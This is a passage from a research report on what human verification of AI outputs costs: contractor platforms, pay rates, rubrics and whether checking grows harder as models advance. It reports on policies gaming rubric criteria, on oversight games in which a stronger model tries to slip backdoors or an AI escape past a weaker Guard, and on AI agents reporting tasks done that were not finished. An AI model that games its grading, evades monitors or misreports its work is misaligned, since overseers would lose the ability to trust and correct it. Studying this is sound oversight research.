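Developers get much of this work from companies that recruit specialists as contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI are in the same business. Mercor began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, and changed direction when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Surge AI reached $25 billion in 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026).

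It is hard to tell how many specialists these companies engage at any one time. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, puts the number of contractors at 30,000 and their total pay at a little over $4 million a day. Divided among five million people, that would be about 80 cents each per day.

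Reports differ even on what the figure of 30,000 counts. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors during 2025. *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine, 2026) gives 30,000 as the number of people who work on Mercor's platform each week, and The Star gives it as the number Mercor pays every day. These three quantities are unlikely to all be 30,000.

Other companies' totals probably also include many people who rarely work. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. DataAnnotation claims over 100,000 professionals in a job advertisement for its law team, but on its page for lawyers it reports just over 400 active legal contributors. They complete about 3,700 tasks a week, or about nine each.

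### What the experts do

*You Could Be Next* draws on interviews with more than 30 workers and describes a long production line. Some people write a request a user might make of a chatbot, an ideal answer, and a rubric for judging other answers. Others grade the rubrics, and still others use the rubrics to grade a model's answers. Advisor Perspectives compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam.

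Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, so contractors first have to find a request that makes it fail. In some projects, teams of bankers or consultants invent a hundred or more documents for an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres. A second team then looks for tasks that a model fails at when working with those documents.

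Only part of this work is verification, such as grading an answer or reviewing a colleague's grade. The rest includes writing ideal answers and a fictional company's emails. Some contractors also judge ordinary conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read real ChatGPT users' messages to help improve OpenAI's models. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, journalists who train AI do something close to editing, since they judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

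### Advertised rates

The best-known figure is $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) took from a Bloomberg report in October. OpenTrain AI's job listing *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) offers $140 to $400 an hour for reviewing legal documents, writing realistic scenarios and evaluating AI answers.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a better idea of the market because it tracks many platforms' public listings. It calculates each platform's median advertised rate, and the table below gives the lowest and highest of those medians for four fields. The table also includes entry-level rates from Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025) and a listing for an attorney from LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026). The top rate comes from Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig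 Economy*, which summarises another Bloomberg report.

| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level annotation | From $15 | 2025 |
| Software and IT | $30 to $110 (platform medians) | November–December 2026 |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | October 2026 |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 (median of all platforms) | November–December 2026 |
| Condensed matter physics | Up to $170 | October 2026 |
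| Finance and accounting | $18 to $180 (platform medians) | November–December 2026 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 (platform medians) | November–December 2026 |
| Law | $20 to $141 (platform medians) | November–December 2026 |
| Law, senior US attorneys | $150 to $200 | May 2026 |
| Civil rights law | $140 to $400 | August 2026 |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists | Up to $1,000 | November 2025 |

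Pay differs between platforms partly because they hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Some of that gap must reflect seniority, since a category such as law covers both assistants and partners. A developer therefore can't tell from the name of a field how expert an evaluator is.

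### Rates paid and prices charged

Contractors often earn less than the advertised maximum. Mercor's reported average in October 2026 was $110 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, $4 million a day would pay for about 36,000 hours. That is a little over an hour a day for each of 30,000 people, which is plausible only if many of them work on few days or for short periods.

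The developer pays more than the contractor receives. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts the contractors' share of Mercor's revenue at about two-thirds. If so, the developer pays about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor receives, or about $165 for an hour at $110. These figures rest on an average because Mercor doesn't publish the prices in individual contracts.

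The difference between what customers pay and what contractors earn may grow. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 per cent by 2030. If contractors' pay were still its only direct cost, customers would pay about $2.27 for each dollar a contractor earned. They might get something extra, such as software in which AI agents can practise, but the price of an expert's hour would be a worse guide to what the expert received.

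The 45 scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study took nine and a half minutes on average to judge a criticism of a paper. At $165 an hour, each judgment would cost about $26. OpenAI's GDPval uses roughly 2,000 hours of expert comparisons for each model, which would cost about $330,000 at the same rate. A developer can easily afford that to evaluate a finished model, but probably not for every small change during training.

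### Total spending

Mercor's accounts provide the firmest evidence of demand. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent of it, or $559 million, came from companies that build AI models. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also looking for customers among Chinese developers.

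Estimates of what the developers spend are much rougher. Lu, whose company sells recruitment software, cites a 2025 Time magazine investigation that found each major developer spending roughly $1 billion a year on data from people. *Feeding the machine*, an article from late 2025, says no good statistics exist, but cites investors and industry insiders who estimate spending of more than $10 billion that year, nearly all of it by about five companies. That would be about $2 billion each, twice Time's figure.

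Either amount is a modest part of a leading developer's costs. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). If it spent between $1 billion and $2 billion on human data, that was equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of that figure.

None of these totals separates spending on checking from spending on writing, which makes it hard to estimate how much verification takes place. Suppose developers spend $10 billion a year at $165 an hour. That buys about 6 million hours of checking if a tenth of the money goes to it, and 30 million if half does. The published figures are compatible with both. They also include work that needs little expertise, such as tagging videos, so revenue growth at Mercor or Surge does not prove that developers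 are verifying more outputs.

### The $30 million example

Suppose a developer wants experts to check 100,000 outputs, with two hours for each, and pays them $150 an hour:

$$100{,}000 \times 2 \times \$150 = \$30\text{ million}$$

If an intermediary keeps a third of what it charges, the developer pays $45 million. The work would take 200,000 hours. If Mercor's contractors average $110 an hour, that is more than the total hours they are paid for in five days.

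One round of training can easily involve more outputs than this. If the policy attempts 10,000 tasks 64 times each, it produces 640,000 outputs, and checking them all by hand would cost $192 million before the intermediary's share.

Now suppose that an expert spends ten hours on a rubric for each task and a model uses the rubric to grade every attempt. The rubric costs $1,500 however many outputs it covers, so the expert cost per output depends on how often the developer reuses it:

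| Outputs graded with each rubric | Expert cost per output | Expert cost of grading 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $150 million |
| 5 | $300 | $30 million |
| 64 | $23 | $2.3 million |
| 320 | $4.70 | $470,000 |
| 1,000 | $1.50 | $150,000 |

A rubric costs less than direct checking once the developer has used it to grade more than five outputs. The developer also pays for the model that applies the rubric, but at an assumed 10 cents per output, that adds only $10,000 for 100,000 outputs.

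Reusing rubrics saves money but reduces the variety of tasks. At 320 outputs per rubric, the developer grades 100,000 attempts at only 313 different tasks, while $30 million of direct checking could cover 100,000 different tasks. A policy eventually stops learning anything useful from repeating the same task. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, estimates that a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times. Most of a rubric's reuse therefore has to come from grading many attempts each time its task is used.

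A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many cheap tasks and fewer expensive ones. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted that developers would soon prefer quality and spend surprisingly large sums on each task. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this prediction, but the arithmetic partly supports it. If 320 attempts at a task each cost $1 in computing, spending another $300 on a better rubric at most roughly doubles the cost of the task, while a bad rubric could make all 320 attempts worthless.

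### Which flaws a rubric catches

Rubrics work best for flaws that an expert can foresee and a model can detect. Someone who asks for a report on the heart drug could have a pharmacist add the criterion "warns against combining the drug with the second medicine". From then on, a model can check for the warning in seconds without the pharmacist's help.

It is also easy to imagine criteria for the misquotation and the statistical test. One could require the model to compare every figure with the cited trial. Another could require a test that allows for repeated readings from one patient, since a statistician who knows the data would anticipate the mistake of ignoring them.

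These three flaws carry 75 per cent of the weight in the earlier worked example. A specialist with two hours for the whole report could confirm at most 75 per cent, even with a critic's help. If the grading model applied the criteria reliably, checking with the rubric would cover the same 75 per cent for $4.70 instead of $300.

But the rubric's author probably would not have thought of patients who changed hospital. A criterion such as "the analysis code is correct" would technically cover the double counting, but the model would still have to find the bug itself, which was supposed to be the expert's job. The skipped case in the proof has the same problem.

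The difference between the two methods grows during training. Suppose the policy learns to avoid the three foreseen flaws but starts swapping the labels on a chart, so that untreated patients appear to be the treated ones. A specialist reading the report might notice, but under a rubric with no criterion about charts, the report would get full marks every time. Experts who check outputs directly at least miss different flaws, and they can react to ones they didn't expect.

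The policy may also learn to satisfy a criterion without doing what the criterion's author wanted, for example by adding a warning about every medicine it can name. Developers and suppliers whom Epoch AI interviewed about training tasks consistently named resistance to such gaming as one of their main requirements, and said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

Revising rubrics is affordable. If an expert spends another ten hours on each rubric after seeing what the policy does, the cost per output rises from $4.70 to $9.40 when the rubric is used on 320 outputs. It also makes sense to write rubrics for requests that the current model fails, because the author will have seen at least some of its actual mistakes. These rubrics will be less useful for mistakes that only a later model makes.

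Comparing rubrics directly with experts would show how well rubric writers anticipate flaws. GDPval's automated grader learned to imitate experts' preferences, so its results provide little evidence about written criteria. A more useful experiment would have experts check a few hundred rubric-graded outputs without seeing the rubric, then count the flaws they confirmed that the rubric had missed. Agreement on the overall score would be a poor substitute, because a rubric and an expert can give a report the same score for different reasons.

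### Experts who use chatbots

A developer that pays for an expert's judgment may get a chatbot's judgment instead. *You Could Be Next* describes a retail specialist who had to invent requests that a model would fail to handle. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for ideas, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

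Intermediaries forbid this, and some of their employees told the magazine that keeping AI-written work out is a constant battle. These few accounts cannot show how common the practice is. The specialist was writing tasks, and someone grading answers might behave differently. But the temptation is at least as strong in grading, because a chatbot can produce a plausible verdict in seconds and nobody may know the right one.

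If contractors secretly passed 20 per cent of the 100,000 outputs to a chatbot, the developer would spend $6 million of its $30 million on AI judgments it could have got for almost nothing. It would also have less protection against errors that AI systems share, and that protection is a large part of the reason for paying people.

### Pay, deadlines and haste

Like pay per item, hourly pay can encourage haste when it comes with a target time. Mercor's contractors described colleagues who admitted going over the target and were gone the next day. One man who feared the same would happen to him turned off the clock and kept working unpaid. Nearly all the workers in *You Could Be Next* said demands grew, deadlines shortened and pay fell as projects went on.

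Clarkson Law Firm, which represents data workers in lawsuits, has heard from people who say they lost all their pay for a task if they exceeded its time limit. These are plaintiffs' allegations, and people with grievances are more likely to contact a lawyer or a journalist. Still, the complaints are similar across sources. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also describes time pressure, along with unclear performance measures and inadequate training.

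A target time limits which flaws an evaluator can confirm, whatever the hourly rate. In the log-normal example from the previous section, evaluators could confirm 82 per cent of flaws with up to eight hours for each, but only 71 per cent with up to three and a half. A developer that sees only the hourly rate would have no reason to suspect that evaluators could confirm fewer flaws.

Haste also biases the verdicts. An evaluator who can't tell whether a critique is right before the deadline has to guess, abandon the task or work unpaid. If evaluators have to give a reason whenever they report a flaw, the quickest guess is that the output is fine. Training on these verdicts would then not penalize the policy for flaws that take a long time to confirm.

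### Cancelled projects

Projects can end with almost no warning. *You Could Be Next* describes a writer whose job writing requests and rubrics was paused by Mercor two days after she started and then cancelled. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose essay Longreads features, was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. Customers cause some of the interruptions. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by July.

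These interruptions are hardest on the workers, but they probably also make checking worse. An evaluator needs time to learn what counts as a serious flaw on a project. If that takes five hours, it uses an eighth of the paid time on a 40-hour project, but half if the project ends after ten hours. Experienced evaluators may also leave for steadier work.

Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, without team leads to answer questions. Tagging videos takes little specialist knowledge, but contractors in law, design and science also complained of managers who gave contradictory instructions or told them to use their own judgment. Even evaluators with good judgment can apply different standards of proof, which gives the model being trained inconsistent rewards for the same flaw.

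### What a second reviewer costs

Intermediaries try to catch bad work by having other contractors review it. In the example, adding an independent second expert doubles the cost of direct checking from $30 million to $60 million. If the two experts disagree on 29 per cent of outputs, as GDPval's experts did, paying a third to spend two hours on each disputed output adds $8.7 million.

Reviewing rubrics is much cheaper. If a second expert spends five hours on each of the 313 rubrics, the total rises from about $470,000 to $700,000. It is also more valuable, because a mistaken criterion can distort the grades of all 320 outputs, while a mistake in a direct check affects only one. A developer that can pay for only one kind of second opinion should usually choose the rubric review.

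Epoch AI's interviewees said it is difficult to keep quality high while producing more tasks, largely because someone has to coordinate more people and assess their work. Reviewers can face the same deadlines and temptations as the people they review. If both use the same chatbot, their agreement adds almost no evidence, even if the developer paid a lot for the review.

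## Does the cost of verification grow faster than the capability gap?

The total effort needed for verification is growing, mainly because AI systems produce much more work for people to check. It is much less clear whether a given flaw becomes harder to confirm as the capability gap between the policy and the evaluator widens. That seems to depend on the kind of flaw, and the evidence so far is indirect.

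### What "faster" means

To compare the cost of verification with the capability gap, we need a unit for the gap. One reasonable choice is the length of the tasks the policy can do, measured in hours of skilled human work. If the policy moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks while the evaluator stays the same, the gap has grown tenfold.

Let *h* be that length, and let *c* be the median time the evaluator needs to confirm a flaw that a critic has pointed out. A simple assumption is that

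$$c \propto h^{k}$$

The effort needed for verification grows more slowly than the capability gap if *k* is below 1, at the same rate if *k* is 1, and faster if *k* is above 1.

| *k* | Time to confirm a flaw when tasks become ten times as long |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as long |
| 1 | 10 times as long |
| 1.5 | 32 times as long |

For a misquoted figure, *k* is close to 0, because comparing the figure with its source takes no longer in a 100-page report than in a 10-page one. For an omission, *k* could be close to 1, because confirming that a report never justifies leaving out some patients may require reading all of it. A *k* above 1 would mean that the evaluator reads more pages and also takes longer over each, perhaps because longer projects involve more unfamiliar ideas.

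### The same check, many more times

Total verification time can rise even if *k* is 0. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 reports, a critic makes four claims about each, and each claim takes 15 minutes to check, for a total of 1,000 hours. The next model has half as many flaws, so the critic makes two claims per report, but people now ask for 3,000 reports. Checking them takes 1,500 hours, 50 per cent more than before, even though each claim still takes 15 minutes.

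Naito makes a general version of this argument. He defines the reviewing load as the number of outputs multiplied by the reviewing time each one needs. He assumes that this load grows by a fixed percentage every year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of reviewing time. Under these assumptions, the load eventually exceeds the reviewers' capacity. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity once delays that point by only 2.6 years.

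The result depends heavily on the assumption about hiring. Naito shows that if reviewing time also grew by a percentage each year, the load would overtake it only by growing at a higher rate. He hasn't fitted the model to data, and he excludes work that a machine can check, but he cites evidence that volumes are rising. Researchers who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on their field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

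Project Glasswing is probably a better example, because the backlog grew even though the people assessing its reports could often confirm a vulnerability just by running the software.

### An economic model of checking

The most detailed argument that verification will fall behind comes from Catalini and colleagues. They write the cost of having a person verify a task as

$$c_H = w(S)\,\frac{t}{S}$$

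*S* is the person's experience, *w*(*S*) is the wage for someone with that experience, and *t* is the time until the task's outcome is known. A person can affordably verify the task if *c<sub>H</sub>* is less than the budget *B*. Catalini and colleagues compare the share of tasks that people can affordably verify with the share that AI systems can do for less than a person's wage. They call the difference the measurability gap and argue that it will keep widening.

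The measurability gap could widen without any check becoming more expensive. Suppose people can affordably verify half of all tasks. If AI systems can cheaply do 30 per cent of tasks this year and 80 per cent in two years, the gap rises from −20 to +30 percentage points, even though *c<sub>H</sub>* stays the same for every task. In the model, the gap widens mainly because more computing power makes AI work cheaper. The prediction is therefore compatible with a *k* of 0.

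Subtracting one share from the other also doesn't show how much the two sets of tasks overlap. If AI systems can do half of all tasks and people can verify half, the gap is zero even if people can verify almost none of the tasks that AI systems can do. Catalini and colleagues measure the overlap separately, as the share of tasks that AI systems can do cheaply and people can affordably verify.

Under the formula, the cost of a check could rise for two reasons. The delay *t* gets longer if AI systems move from fixing bugs, where the result is visible in seconds, to choosing research projects, where it may take years. Experience may also become scarcer. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over the routine work through which junior staff become experts, and today's experts to turn what they know into training data. Even if they are right, the loss of junior work would take years to reduce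 the number of senior specialists.

The wait for an outcome can be longer than the check itself. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. That makes sense for an investor, even one who needs only an afternoon to read a proposal. But an evaluator checking the misquotation in the heart-drug report can stop after finding the right page of the trial, so hours of work would be a better measure of *t*.

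Catalini and colleagues also treat any check that a machine can perform, such as a unit test, as part of the AI system's work. Their model therefore defines verification as the checks that remain after tools have done the easy ones. This is a reasonable way to study labour markets, but it makes human checking look demanding even when the total effort of confirming flaws is falling.

### Do experts' wages rise faster than their speed?

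In the formula, more experience makes a check faster but also raises the wage. Suppose, as an illustration, that the wage is proportional to *S<sup>z</sup>*. Then

$$c_H \propto t\,S^{\,z-1}$$

If *z* is 1, the higher wage exactly cancels the higher speed. If *z* is 1.5, a person with twice the experience earns 2.83 times as much and takes half as long, so each check costs 1.41 times as much. If *z* is 0.8, the same check costs 13 per cent less.

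Catalini and colleagues write that pay for scarce expertise often rises faster than experience, which corresponds to a *z* above 1. They warn of a "verification cost disease" in which experts check faster but each check costs more.

If anyone can do the check given enough time and *z* is above 1, the beginner is always cheapest, so nobody would ever hire the expert. Expensive experts matter only when less experienced people cannot confirm the flaw at all. The cost of a check therefore grows with the capability gap only if the minimum experience needed to confirm a flaw grows too, which is plausible but a further assumption.

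Even then, wages alone would raise the cost of a check slowly. Suppose the minimum experience doubles whenever the policy's tasks become ten times as long. With *z* at 1.5, the cost of a check rises by a factor of 1.41 while the gap widens by a factor of ten, so *k* is about 0.15. For wages alone to bring *k* to 1, the minimum experience would have to rise a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in task length. If the hours of checking also grew in proportion to task length, *k* would be about 1.15, but most of that would come from the hours.

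Advertised rates for AI training work run from $15 an hour to $400 for some lawyers. These rates show what expertise costs but not how much faster it makes a check, so they cannot establish the value of *z*. The gain in speed also varies too much between flaws to be captured by one number. In the earlier worked example, the specialist costs four times as much per hour as the generalist. The specialist confirms the unsuitable statistical test 60 times as fast, so that check costs one-fifteenth as much, but confirms the missed drug interaction only twice as fast, so that check costs twice as much.

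### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Experiments with mismatched AI models test the effect of the capability gap more directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles in four games. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Guard is 400 points weaker.

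| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a story that a third model narrates | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the Guard has rating *E<sub>G</sub>* and the Houdini has rating *E<sub>H</sub>*, the Guard's chance of winning is

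$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time. A player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11, and a player 800 points behind wins about one in 101.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in every game, then related both to its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The 400-point gap in the table is a difference in general ratings. It can matter a lot in one game and very little in another, which is why the result for debate is so much better than for the other games.

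The percentages are predictions from the fitted relationships, not observed win rates. They describe nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues looked for the number of steps with the best chance of success, so by their estimate, having the weak model oversee the strongest one directly would do no better.

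These low rates do not show that a more capable Houdini makes oversight harder in every game. In Debate and Wargames, Houdinis with higher general ratings did about as well as lower-rated ones. The poor result in Wargames therefore seems to come mainly from the Guard's weakness, and the Guard might have done about as badly against a less capable opponent. In Mafia, models improved in both roles as their general ratings rose, but they improved faster as Guards.

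Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis won Backdoor Code more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked and still passed the program's tests. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the Guard, so their higher win rate is not evidence that flaws become harder to notice as the capability gap widens.

The games also leave out most of what would help a human evaluator. The Guards were AI models with no critic to tell them where to look, and Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to people. The results measure how often a Guard succeeded under fixed rules, but not how much extra time or money would have turned a failure into a success. But real opponents could be harder to catch than those in the games, since two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge and real attacks can be spread over many files.

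### Longer tasks

The length of the tasks that AI systems can do is growing quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures it with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

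If *k* were 1, a flaw that took an hour to confirm would take ten hours a year later and 100 hours the year after that. If *k* were 0, it would still take an hour. We can't estimate *k* from time horizons, because they measure how long people take to do the work, and the 27-hour tasks have answers that METR can check.

They may also overstate how long the work would take someone who knows the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the people METR timed were skilled but had little prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. Much real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code, which an outside evaluator would lack.

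AI systems are not as far ahead on tasks that require judgment, and people may still lead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

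Training is a likely explanation. Developers can reward a model most reliably when they can check its answers, so its ability grows fastest on tasks that are easy to check. On tasks that are hard to check, training has done less to widen the capability gap. This gives some protection against the worst case, but the protection would weaken if skills that models learn on easily checked tasks carried over to the harder ones.

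### Judging long runs on a computer

Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing produce long records, so they are a useful test of whether length affects verification. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 AI models to judge whether the agent had done what the user asked in 1,019 such runs, some of them 100 steps long. The best judge was right on 89.7 per cent of the full set, but on only 69.7 per cent of 284 especially hard runs.

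Sun and colleagues write that length makes verification harder, but the fall in performance on the hard runs doesn't measure that effect. They chose these mostly from runs their human annotators had disagreed on, and deliberately included more failures. A judge that rejected every hard run would have been correct on about 70 per cent of them.

Comparing judges' accuracy on short and long runs can mislead too. Failed runs were much longer than successful ones, and the judges wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. Suppose a judge recognises 95 per cent of successes and 70 per cent of failures, whatever their length. If 60 per cent of short runs and 20 per cent of long ones succeed, the judge will be right on 85 per cent of short runs and 75 per cent of long ones. Its accuracy would fall by ten percentage points even though length had no effect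 on its ability to judge. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to compare short and long failures of the same kind.

Giving the judges more screenshots also made little difference. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16, accuracy moved by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy much more, by 7.2 points on average. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account, and in two-thirds of their errors they accepted a task that the agent had not finished.

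A person with a specific critique might confirm many of these errors quickly. If a critic says that the agent never saved the edited file, the evaluator can look in the folder without reading the other 99 steps. Without a critique, checking takes much longer. The human annotators read every screenshot, thought and action. Their work, including three independent verdicts per run and later reviews, took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final set. Under that procedure, checking time should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run. Much of the apparent growth in verification time may therefore come from certifying whole outputs rather than confirming single flaws.

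### Hard to find and quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture is the best example of a large capability gap with a check that takes very little work. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is invertible, so no two inputs give the same output.

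In July 2026, mathematicians learned that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the example, which came from the AI model Fable:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

An evaluator has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map sends at least two different points to the same place. Computer algebra software can establish the first almost immediately. Anyone who can handle fractions can check the second by substituting (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), which both go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

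The map was harder to find than to check. Its determinant could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them are zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

This counterexample, like any other, exists only because the claim is false. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, and if it is true there, confirming it will require someone to check a proof. A counterexample can also settle a question without explaining the answer. Tao called the bare formula "a massive miracle" and wrote his article to make the construction easier to understand. But for training, the evaluator only needs to know that the flaw is real.

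The example also shows why the policy's lead over the evaluator can be a poor guide to how much work checking takes. A critic as capable as the policy can use its ability to produce better evidence. If a future policy asserts a false theorem and a critic replies with a formula like this one, a student could confirm the flaw without understanding how either model works.

### When the checker is only slightly better

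A small experiment with AI checkers suggests that the effect of relative ability varies between tasks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They used how improbable the answer's words were under the second model to predict whether the answer was wrong. The check took little compute because the second model didn't have to write anything.

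The paper then uses a correlation to test whether the method worked better when the checker's own accuracy exceeded the other model's by a wider margin. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Test | Correlation with the checker's lead | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.63 | 0.03 |
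| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 | 0.43 |

On MMLU, some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different developers. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models with different training make different mistakes, so one can detect the other's errors without being more capable overall. On TriviaQA, the checker needs facts that the other model lacks, which would explain why a larger lead in capability helped.

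These results are encouraging for the use of varied checkers but only weakly relevant to a policy that outperforms its evaluator, because the checker in every pair was at least as accurate as the model it checked. In one pair whose accuracy differed by a single point on TriviaQA, the method did worse than guessing. All the models were small, and there were only a dozen or so pairs per test. With three tests, there was about a 9 per cent chance of at least one *p*-value as low as 0.03 by luck.

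### Twice as much code at one company

Software companies are a natural place to look for a rise in verification effort, because AI has already increased how much code people have to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

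The share of changes later reverted did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If flaws in AI-written code had become much harder to confirm, we might expect more of them to get through review and cause problems later. These results are some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, as He and colleagues conclude.

But the revert rate includes only the flawed changes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, of which 50 are flawed, and its staff notice and revert 20. Later it merges 3,000 changes, of which 300 are flawed. Its staff know the new code less well, and they notice and revert only 60. The revert rate is 2 per cent both times, although the share of flawed changes has doubled. Teams can also repair a faulty change without reverting it, and some flaws appear only after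 the study ends. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain.

The company's reviewing changed much more than its revert rate did:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

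The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Based on these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before but commented on only about 1.7 times as many, not much more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

So the company limited the work of verification partly by doing less of it. With about three times as many changes, checking each one as carefully as before would have taken about three times as much work, even if each check had taken the same time. Individual checks may also have become somewhat slower. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from a person's first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, a modest difference next to the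 threefold rise in volume. That time includes waiting, so the extra work could be smaller or larger.

Other organisations may have maintained human review better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI authorship. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific users of AI accounted for most of the difference.

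### Which flaws become more expensive

This evidence supports different answers for different kinds of flaws. The table lists a judgment for each kind, assuming a critic has already pointed out the flaw.

| What confirming the flaw takes | Likely effect of a wider capability gap |
|---|---|
| Running a demonstration | Little or none |
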